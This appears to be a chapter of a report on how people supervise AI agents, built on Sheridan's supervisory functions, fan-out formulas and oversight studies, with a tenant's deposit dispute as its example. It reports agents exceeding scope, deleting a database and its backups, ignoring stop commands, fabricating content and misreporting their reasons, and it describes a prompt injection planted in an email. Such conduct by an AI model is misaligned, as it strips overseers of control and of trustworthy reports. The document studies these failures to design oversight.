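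Staff can also ask clients an open question about what the product is like. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects the public's metaphors for AI and scores them for warmth, competence and resemblance to a person. It cautions that warm, human-like metaphors may encourage unwarranted trust. If many clients compare the product to a friend or a solicitor, the charity has a problem that its list of duties might have missed.

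Suppose 30 clients see the name "Deposit Copilot" and another 30 see "Deposit letter drafter". If 24 in the first group and 12 in the second expect a warning about a missed deadline, the name very probably causes some of that expectation. If the product gives no such warning, the charity should add one or drop "Copilot".

Sixty people are enough to reveal a large difference in expectations, but probably not a difference in how often people accept wrong answers. The charity would need about 1,500 answers from each group to reliably detect a change from 62% to 57%, and more if each person gave several answers. Few charities could run a trial that large, and a deadline check would probably help their clients more than choosing the best name.

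## Supervising agents with Sheridan's five functions

Supervisory control seems to fit chatbots badly, but agents may make it relevant again. A chatbot answers and stops, so there is nothing to supervise between messages. An agent keeps running toward a goal, and a person can step in, much as with the machines that human factors researchers studied. If this holds up under testing, designers can reuse the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's work.

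Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control in two senses. In the strict sense, the computer acts on what it senses without waiting for the person. In the broader sense, it only has to turn a command into detailed actions, even without feedback. An assistant that drafts the tenant's letter fits the broader sense at most, because it never learns what the landlord did. An agent that reads the landlord's replies and answers them fits the strict sense. They add that a supervisor may not know which kind of system is running, because everything passes through the computer either way. The tenant could easily be unsure too, since she makes both requests in the same text box.

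### Five functions and three loops

A simplified boiler in a power station shows what each of the five functions involves:

1. **Plan.** The operator decides what the computer should control, sets sub-goals and decides when to shut down. Here, the plan is to raise the pressure in three stages.
2. **Teach.** The operator enters the target pressures and the time between them.
3. **Monitor.** The operator watches the gauges and makes small adjustments while the automatic control continues.
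4. **Intervene.** A pump fails, so the operator stops the sequence and controls the water by hand.
5. **Learn.** The operator notices that the pump struggled at the second stage and plans a slower start next time.

Three loops connect these functions. The inner loop is within monitoring, where the operator adjusts a target, watches the result and adjusts again. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to teaching, as when the operator enters a new sequence after the pump failure. The outer loop runs from learning to the next plan and may take weeks. Some later accounts draw only two loops and use "inner" for the one from intervening to teaching, so the meaning of "inner loop" depends on the account.

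The computer can do part of a function. In the nuclear power stations that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic safeguards responded to extreme abnormalities, while people took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening faults. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, most people in the field thought human supervisors did far better than computers in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could write the equations for those circumstances.

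### The tenant as supervisor

The tenant's fourth request, that the assistant send her letter and pursue the reply, involves all five functions. She plans by deciding to ask for £900, accept no less than £700 and file a claim after a month. She teaches the agent by typing these instructions and connecting her email. She monitors it by reading the correspondence, and intervenes by stopping it or phoning the landlord. Afterwards, she may learn that she should have asked for a signed inventory when she moved in.

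The timing is very different, though. Pressure in a boiler changes continuously, so an operator who sees it climbing may have time to act before it becomes dangerous. In the dispute, nothing happens for days while the landlord thinks, and then the agent reads his reply and answers it within a minute. The tenant has plenty of time to monitor but almost none to intervene before the email is sent. A designer could have the agent hold each message for an hour and notify her, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The delay would matter little in a dispute that lasts for weeks.

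The outer loop is also weak because the tenant may never have another deposit dispute, whereas the operator will start the boiler again. A housing charity could make better use of what she learned, because it will have another client with the same problem.

### How developers supervise coding agents

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tested Sheridan's functions on people who supervise agents every day. They observed 19 developers with three to 26 years of experience, four of them graduate students. Each brought a task from a real project, such as fixing a bug in a trading system or moving a blog to a new database, and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's framework and asked participants to spend about half an hour drawing how they supervise agents, with stages and loops.

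The researchers built a first version of their framework from eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop. Seven stages remained:

| Stage | What the developer does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and criteria for success | More planning, then the agent starts |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works | Wait, Review, or a new Plan if something is badly wrong |
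| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Reads the code, runs tests and tries the result | Teach, Manual Fix or the next task |
| Teach | Prompts the agent to correct a problem | Monitor or Wait, then Review again |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review again |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that will guide the agent (optional) | The next Plan |

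Sheridan's supervisor makes a plan, then teaches it to the machine by translating it into commands. The developers wrote their plans in ordinary language and the agent acted on them directly, so there was no separate teaching step at the start. They taught the agent only when correcting it after a review. Skipping the translation saves work, but translation also exposes gaps in the plan. An operator who has to enter three pressures soon discovers that nobody has decided the third, whereas an agent can fill the gap with a guess. Some developers in online discussions restored this check by having the agent interview them about missing details, or by having a second model criticise the plan.

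Participants also distinguished waiting from monitoring. One used the waiting time to plan other work, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan and Hennessy describe classical supervisors' behaviour as intermittent too, but an operator who looks away from a boiler usually has an alarm to call them back. A developer who leaves an agent running has an alarm only if somebody has set one up, and must work out what happened when they return. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* makes the general point that an operator must estimate the state of a system before deciding whether to help it.

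Review became a separate stage because finished code needs much more examination than a heated boiler. A gauge shows whether the boiler has reached its pressure, but a program can run properly and still do something its developer didn't want. Park and colleagues say that Sheridan included this assessment in monitoring. He came closer to separating it in another paper from the same period, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984). That paper lists six functions, including discovering when the machine has failed or finished, which is still a smaller job than deciding whether the result is good.

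The fourth change is that the developers not only learned, as the supervisor does in Sheridan's framework, but also stored what they had learned in instruction files for the agent. This makes sense because the agent may start each task without remembering the last one. It could also leave the developers knowing less, because a rule in a file still works after the person who wrote it has forgotten the reason for it.

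Sheridan's "intervene" is no longer a stage. Developers could stop an agent mid-task and return to planning, but in the framework they make most corrections after the agent has finished, by teaching it or fixing the work themselves. This works because code normally stays in draft until someone accepts it. But if the tenant's agent sends messages as soon as it writes them, she can review them only after the landlord has received them.

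### What developers discuss online

Park and colleagues then applied their framework to discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts made between May and August 2026 in three developer forums. A language model removed irrelevant posts and marked passages that matched any of the seven stages. The researchers kept the 102 threads with the most marked passages, for a total of 12,912 comments.

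The first 30 threads analysed contained 1,114 relevant quotations. Review accounted for 366 of these (33%), updating assets for 230 (21%) and planning for 204 (18%). Monitoring accounted for only 73 (7%), about the same as waiting. These counts reflect what people wrote about, so they don't show how developers spent their time. The threads also can't confirm that there are seven stages, because the model selected threads that matched those stages and was unlikely to include one about an eighth kind of supervision.

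The discussions are more informative about what goes wrong. Agents changed the criteria for success, made assumptions nobody had asked for and added work outside the plan. One developer treated any such addition as a problem, even if it looked reasonable. Another noticed that the scope drifted over long sessions as the agent built on its own earlier assumptions. Repeated correction could therefore cause more drift by making the session longer.

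Developers responded by putting more effort into planning. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could change and what it must not touch. Before starting, another defined "done" as one passing test and no changes outside a named file. The tenant could write a similar contract in three lines. The agent may write only to the landlord, must not mention her new address, and must stop when he offers £700 or more.

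Some developers used hooks, which are small programs that run at a set point, such as after every edit. One said that an agent may read a written rule and give it less weight as the conversation gets longer, but a hook runs every time. The tenant's first line would make a good hook, because software can check an address. The second would be harder to turn into a hook, because an agent can reveal where she lives without writing the full address.

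Developers also gave some of the supervision to other agents. One developer ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a reviewer told to look for everything tended to give generic advice. Others kept part of the work for themselves, including one who periodically rewrote a risky piece of code by hand to keep track of how the system worked.

None of this shows which practices are effective. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether careful planning reduced errors, which they suggest for later studies. Their participants were all experienced, and 40 minutes is too short to show how supervision changes over weeks. The diagrams are the most doubtful evidence. Park and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just seen five stages and some loops may draw stages and loops, even after hearing that they don't have to.

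### Interviews without Sheridan's diagram

A second study provides a partial check on this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 16 used agents several times a week. The researchers let participants define oversight themselves, then asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

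They found that developers oversaw agents in four ways. In a priori control, developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. In co-planning, they worked out the approach with the agent and divided the job into small parts. In real-time monitoring, they watched the agent work, and in post hoc review, they checked the result.

Co-planning and review closely match two of the stages that Park and colleagues found, so those stages probably don't come only from the diagram. The evidence for the order of the stages is weaker, because questions about before, during and after will produce answers in that order. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that participants distinguished co-planning from monitoring without prompting.

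The interviewees rarely monitored their agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the interviewees delegated small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Redirecting an agent mid-task also worked badly. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start a new run because it didn't get back on track. In Sheridan's terms, the loop from intervening to teaching often failed.

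Many developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work, though some read every line, especially when adding to a large existing system. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, judged that the lines "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers.

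Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. This is fair, but the shortcuts can still fail because an agent can depart from its plan, and two agents can share a wrong assumption.

### Testing Sheridan's assumptions

Sheridan's five functions describe fairly well what people do with agents. Whether the functions work as they did in a plant depends on four assumptions about the machine and its task.

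The first is that the supervisor can measure the state of the process. Sheridan distinguished the true state, the measurements of it and the beliefs that a person or computer holds about it. He measured knowledge as the reduction in uncertainty between having no idea and holding a particular belief:

*K* = log₂ *n* − *H*

Here *n* is the number of possible states and *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Suppose the landlord may have sent no reply, refused, offered part of the money or agreed to pay it all. An agent that is certain he hasn't replied has 2 bits of knowledge (log₂ 4 − 0), the maximum, even if he offered half yesterday. Sheridan therefore needed a second measure, for how well a belief corresponds to a reference such as the truth:

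*C* = Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

In this formula, *p* is the probability the agent gives to each state and *q* is the probability in the reference. A higher *C* means a worse match. If the agent gave a probability of one-eighth to the offer that arrived, *C* is 3 bits. If it gave that offer a probability of zero, *C* is infinite, and Sheridan notes that under the normal rules of probability, no evidence could then change the agent's belief.

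A boiler's gauge gives a reading that doesn't depend on the controller's beliefs. An agent's progress report usually comes from the same model that did the work, so it isn't an independent measurement. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, but confident about them anyway. The tenant can check her email account to see which messages were sent and received, but she has no independent way to tell whether the landlord is about to give in.

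The second assumption is that someone has a usable model of how the process behaves. Controllers contained equations or if-then rules, and operators had a rougher version in their heads. Nobody has an equation that predicts what the landlord will do, and the agent's own behaviour can change during the job. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent began doing things the developer hadn't asked for. The contrast between plants and agents is smaller in emergencies, where Sheridan and Hennessy say the equations were also missing, but plant operators at least had a good model for ordinary days.

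The third assumption is that a command has only one meaning. This is true of a target pressure but not of "accept a reasonable offer". Sheridan knew about this problem and described it using fuzzy sets, in which something can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. For the tenant, £850 might count as reasonable to a degree of 0.9 and £450 to a degree of 0.2. In a fuzzy set, someone has specified these degrees, but an agent interprets "reasonable" without showing any such scale and may interpret it differently on the next run. The tenant can avoid this by giving the agent a number.

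More detail doesn't always help, because an agent can also follow an instruction too literally. One developer gave the example of telling an agent that a journey goes from X to Y with a break at T. The agent builds a stop at T into the program, but the developer wanted a setting for how long any stop should last.

The last assumption is that the system stays within its task. A boiler controller can fail badly, but it can't take on a different task. Sheridan and Hennessy expected the human supervisor to set the sub-goals, whereas an agent sets many of its own and can choose one that its user would have forbidden. In 2026, some agents went beyond their authorised scope in ways much more serious than writing unrequested code. None of Sheridan's functions is specifically about preventing this, because a machine with a few fixed commands hardly needed such a safeguard.

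### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a philosophical answer to the same difficulty in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They observe that Sheridan developed his framework for physical systems with "clear ground truth", and argue that monitoring fails for agents in a more basic way. Someone who reviews every action loses the benefit of delegating, but would see the harm too late by reviewing only the overall pattern.

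They therefore want people to do more of the supervising before the agent acts. In anticipatory oversight, the user gives the agent a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for handing a decision back. The agent works within this agenda, and the user later inspects the results and revises the agenda. This approach keeps three of Sheridan's functions (planning, teaching and learning) and reserves intervention mostly for conditions set in advance. The agenda would also supply the limits that Sheridan's list lacks.

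The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. The argument is convincing at that speed, but the tenant's agent might send 30 messages a month, which she could read in an evening. A person can still monitor a slow agent, and when monitoring fails, the cause is more likely to be boredom or lack of knowledge than the structure of the task.

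The most useful part of the account for an evaluator is its distinction between proximal and distal reasons. A proximal reason concerns the next action, such as answering the landlord's question today. A distal reason is a broader plan or value, such as keeping the peace because he is an old friend of her father's. An agent can satisfy the proximal reason for every email and still fail the distal one by ruining the friendship. Baum and colleagues adopt an earlier definition, under which a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

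An evaluator can test this by giving the agent the same dispute 20 times with the instruction to recover as much as possible, and 20 times with the instruction to settle without a quarrel. If readers who don't know which instruction produced which letters can't tell the two sets apart, the agent isn't tracking the tenant's broader aim.

Baum and colleagues also argue that the user should answer for what the agent does, even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Their argument fits a manager who writes the rules for an office agent. The tenant has much less chance to take precautions if the product hides its settings or never prompts her for her limits, so designers have a reason to give her real ways to take them before anyone holds her responsible.

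### Which functions carry over

Agents do restore the person's activities in supervisory control, but they only partly restore the conditions that made those activities effective. The table shows how far each function is restored and what the tenant's agent would need. The last two rows are additions to Sheridan's list.

| Function | Verdict | What the product should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Carries over, with more depending on it | Questions about her lowest acceptable sum and the tone she wants |
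| Teach | Changes, because it merges with planning and returns as correction | A restatement of her instructions before the agent starts |
| Monitor | Carries over for events, but less well for quality | A list of messages taken from the email account, not written by the model |
| Intervene | Changes, because stopping is easier than undoing | A delay before sending and a stop button that takes effect at once |
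| Learn | Changes, because some of the lessons go into files | Notes that she can read and correct |
| Review | Missing as a separate function | A chance to check the text before it leaves |
| Set limits | Missing | Restrictions enforced by software |

Approval prompts can provide the review, if people read them.

### From developers to consumers

Neither study included ordinary consumers. Park and colleagues think their stages may apply to agents that work with browsers, documents and messages, but expect review to depend more on human judgment there. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the same difficulties to be worse for other users, since experienced developers probably understand agents better than most people.

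The stages will probably still apply, because almost anyone who delegates a job has to describe it, leave it for a while and look at the result. But how well people carry them out may depend on the task. Developers can run tests, compare two versions of a file and restore the old one. They also repeat similar tasks, so an hour spent on an instruction file can help them many times. The tenant negotiating by email has none of these advantages.

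Waiting is likely to transfer most easily from developers to tenants because it takes no skill. Tenants will probably trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects more often than developers do, since developers only occasionally work in an unfamiliar programming language, while most tenants don't know tenancy law at any point in their dispute. Detailed planning is the least likely to transfer, because developers learned what to specify from earlier failures. A charity could do much of the planning for its clients by writing a standard set of limits with a housing lawyer and updating it after each case. The outer loop, from learning back to planning, would then run through the charity.

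The charity could check these predictions in a small trial. Twenty clients would each supervise an agent in a test email account for two weeks while a staff member played the landlord. The charity would not show the clients Sheridan's functions first. The software would record when they opened the correspondence, what limits they set and whether they changed anything. In the second week, the agent would draft an offer below the client's stated minimum and hold it for a day before sending. If most clients had planned in detail but only a few caught the offer, the charity would know to focus on limits that the software enforces.

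## Deciding how many agents to supervise and when to step in

The tenant supervises one agent, but an adviser at a housing charity might supervise one for each client. She has to decide how many she can handle at once and when to check their work. Robotics researchers have a formula for the number, but it works less well for agents than for robots. Most of the evidence on when people step in comes from companies that sell agents.

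### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed in 2003 that it depends on two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. The formula is:

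fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose each of the adviser's agents can run for 30 minutes unattended and then needs six minutes of her time. While one agent runs, she can attend to five others, so her fan-out is 30/6 + 1 = 6. If each review takes 20 minutes, her fan-out falls to 30/20 + 1 = 2.5, and she can manage only two agents. A tenant with one agent and six-minute reviews would spend six of every 36 minutes, or one-sixth of her time, attending to it.

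Most of the interaction time goes to thinking. The adviser has to pick the dispute that needs her, recall what the landlord has offered, decide what to do and tell the agent. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the need to recover context probably limited fan-out most, however capable the machines became.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off, and 5.1 when they planned a way round. The last figure rose to 9.1 when there were fewer obstacles. However, slowing the simplest robots to a third of their top speed also raised their fan-out, from 0.9 to 2.5. A high fan-out can therefore accompany poor results, as it would for an agent that wrote to landlords only once a month and recovered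 very few deposits.

### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that the operator notices each machine's need at once and is free to respond. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected this in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* by adding waiting times. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of course slides on that paper, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) distinguish waiting in a queue while the operator helps another aircraft from waiting for the operator to respond to a new situation. Both are added to the interaction time in the denominator. If the adviser's agents wait four minutes on average, her fan-out is 30/(6 + 4) + 1 = 4, instead of 6. This figure is cautious, because she may be doing useful work for another client during some of those minutes.

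In a simulation with unmanned aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control fell by up to 67% when they included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator. These delays came mainly from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, waiting times lowered the predicted number by 36%.

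Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in a later experiment that waiting also gets worse as the operator gets busier. The adviser therefore can't measure the delay with two agents and assume it will be the same with six. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older fan-out models are generally too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how people behave. The formula is best treated as an upper limit.

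### When a neglected agent looks fine

A simple robot stops when it hits a tree, so anyone can see when its neglect time has ended. But even a robot can seem to be making good progress when it needs redirecting. Olsen and Goodrich describe one that heads quickly towards its target while entering a dead end. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they stopped making progress, but the figures were consistently too high because real users saw the dead ends coming and redirected the robots early. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command.

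The robots' users could watch the maze, but the adviser can't see when an agent is going wrong. An agent with the wrong country's deadline will keep sending polite, well-written emails at its usual speed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares people and agents on the same tasks, found that agents were more efficient but did lower-quality work, with fabricated content and misused tools. An agent that can't open the tenancy agreement might invent the rent instead of stopping. Activity time doesn't reveal these errors, because an agent that works all night on a false assumption still scores very well.

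Records of long runs can also hide human help. In *Agents of Chaos*, most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person noticing a failure, restarting a job or telling the agent to check its email.

A charity could instead define neglect time by the quality of the work. It would run agents on old disputes in a test account, pause them after different lengths of time and have a housing lawyer judge whether each was still on track. Suppose 90% are on track after 30 minutes, and agents go wrong at a constant rate. The share still on track after *t* minutes is then 0.9^(*t*/30), and the neglect time depends on the standard the charity chooses:

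| Share that must be on track | Neglect time | Fan-out with six minutes of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 minutes | 6 |
| 95% | 15 minutes | 3.4 |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 1.5 |

(A time horizon can't replace this test, because it measures the length of the task, not of the agent's run.)

Interaction time is also harder to estimate for agents, because it grows with the amount of output. An operator can check a robot's position at a glance, however far it has travelled, but the adviser has to read what her agent has written. Suppose she needs one minute to recall the case, plus one minute for every six minutes of the agent's work. A 30-minute run takes six minutes to review, which gives a fan-out of 6. A two-hour run takes 21 minutes to review, which gives a fan-out of 6.7. Fan-out stays below 7 however long the agent runs, because the reading alone takes one-sixth of the running time. She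 could raise her fan-out by skimming, but she would miss more errors.

### Five ways to step in

The adviser also has to choose where in an agent's work she will look. The main options fail in different ways.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | A single action that looks wrong | Harm that builds up over reasonable steps, and anything approved from habit | Approvals get faster, and planted errors get through |
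| Approval for risky actions only | Offers, threats, payments and deletions | Risky actions that the software treats as safe, such as a friendly email that concedes the carpet | The log has a harmful action with no request before it |
| Checkpoints at set stages | A bad plan or assumption before more work depends on it | Whatever happens between checkpoints | The supervisor is asked about something already done |
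| Review at the end | Contradictions and gaps in the whole result | Harm that has already reached other people | The landlord answers a message the adviser has never read |
| Stop control | Harm in progress that someone has noticed | Fast or unnoticed actions | The agent carries on, or stops too late |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default in which users had to approve every file change and command, so they couldn't start a long task and leave. Some turned off the checks altogether. Others may keep the prompts but stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Skitka's experiment, a "Verify" prompt had no significant effect.

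*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of permission requests. This rate doesn't prove that they approve out of habit, since a perfect supervisor would approve 98% of requests if only 2% of the requested actions were harmful. An evaluator needs to know what share of the harmful requests people refuse.

An agent that asks for approval only before risky actions interrupts its user less often. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes several consumer agents that work roughly this way, including Muse, which asks permission before sending messages or making purchases. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check whether each action looks destructive before it runs. The programmer Willison thinks this is better than constant approval, but points out that it would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. He worries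 more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a landlord could put a line in an email telling the agent to accept half the deposit.

Checkpoints work only if they come before the harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed how the system recorded its actions, but only six showed where a person could step in, and two showed how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public, but a buyer should still ask where the checkpoints are, because a log can't undo a sent email. Shi and DiFranzo would put human attention before actions that are hard to reverse, at moments of high uncertainty, and where an action affects someone other than the user. Almost every email to a landlord meets at least one of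 these conditions.

A stop control works only if a person notices the problem and has enough time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Another agent began deleting a user's Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. A typed "stop" may be just another message for the model to interpret, so the charity should test the stop button while an agent is busy and make sure the button cuts off access to the email account.

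The adviser will probably need a combination. She could check each agent's plan at the start, approve any message that makes an offer, a concession or a threat, and read the rest at the end of the day. She would not catch a routine message that gives away something important until after it was sent, but she would have few enough approval requests to read each one properly.

### Usage data from 2025 and 2026

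Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's products. In Claude Code, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

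This is plausible, but the figures don't show that individual users changed their behavior. They cover users who joined after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have liked auto-approval from the start. Someone who turns off approvals also has to interrupt the agent to redirect it, whereas a new user who still approves each action can do so at the next prompt. Not every interruption catches a mistake. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections about 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time.

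Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An independent test, *PersonaCUABench* (2026), had less encouraging results. It gave agents computer tasks from simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On the information tasks, where most of the omissions were, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions asked across all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

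When a task involved taking an action and the user wanted to review it first, agents asked for confirmation in 78% of cases. In some of the other 22%, the agent may have got stuck before there was anything to confirm, but the figure is another reason to have the software enforce approvals.

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies built on its models. Only 0.8% of their actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so the share would be much higher for an agent that writes to landlords.

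Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared two products from Perplexity, an AI search company, using sessions that began with nearly identical requests. The search product worked for 33 seconds per session and the agent, Computer, for 26 minutes. People who used the agent sent more follow-up messages that checked or extended the work. They also showed dissatisfaction with 55% fewer of their requests, but this doesn't establish that the agent's work was accurate, since users can be satisfied with answers that contain made-up figures.

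Yang (2026), in an article also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, assumes that checking takes a fixed amount of effort, which makes agents most worthwhile for long tasks. This is reasonable if long results take about as much time to check as short ones, as with a program that has good automatic tests. It doesn't hold for the adviser, who has more to read when an agent has done more.

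Both studies use a company's data about its own products, and outsiders can't inspect the sessions. Anthropic also had Claude classify the interactions, and warns that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Independent experiments would help, but most seem to test the agents without the people who supervise them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. It did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments with human participants, which were outside its scope.

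### Pushed out of the loop, or supervising by exception

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers design agents around speed and task success and neglect what supervisors need. A user has to judge each approval request while pursuing her own goal, often with more text than she has time to read, so she takes shortcuts. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill and situational awareness she would need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may then feed back into the training of later systems.

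They want developers to slow people down at selected points and help them recover the context when they return to an agent. They also want organisations to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a position paper, and much of the evidence is from chatbots and older automation. For agents, the paper relies partly on Dhanorkar's interview study, which Passi co-wrote. That study describes developers' shortcuts but doesn't measure how many errors the developers missed.

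Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users may approve individual actions less often because they have learned to supervise by exception, leaving routine work alone and stepping in when something looks wrong. On this view, a supervisor needs to be able to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues also think constant approvals wear people out. The disagreement is about whether someone who has stopped approving each action still knows enough to notice trouble.

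The aircraft simulation gives some reason for doubt, since operators lost track even when they had to handle only exceptions. Programmers may do better because they can test their code. But Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, which is the tenant's situation.

Interruption rates don't show how well someone is supervising. Suppose two supervisors each oversee 100 turns, four of which contain a serious error, and each interrupts nine, a rate of 9%. The first stops all four errors before they do harm. The second catches only one, too late to prevent harm, and interrupts eight harmless turns.

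An experiment that could separate the two views would randomly assign people to approve every action, approve only risky ones, or step in when they choose, and follow them for several months. The researchers would plant harmful actions and record whether each person stopped them, whether they did so before the action took effect, and how many harmless actions they also stopped. At the start and end, the researchers would also test how well people could do the task without an agent.

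If supervision by exception works, people who choose when to step in should stop at least as many harmful actions as people who must approve every action, and continue to do so as they gain experience. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people should stop fewer harmful actions over time, even if they interrupt more often, and their unaided work should get worse. Displays that help people recover the context should then reverse some of the decline. By varying the number of agents per person, the researchers could also show a charity how many fewer agents its advisers can supervise than the formula predicts.
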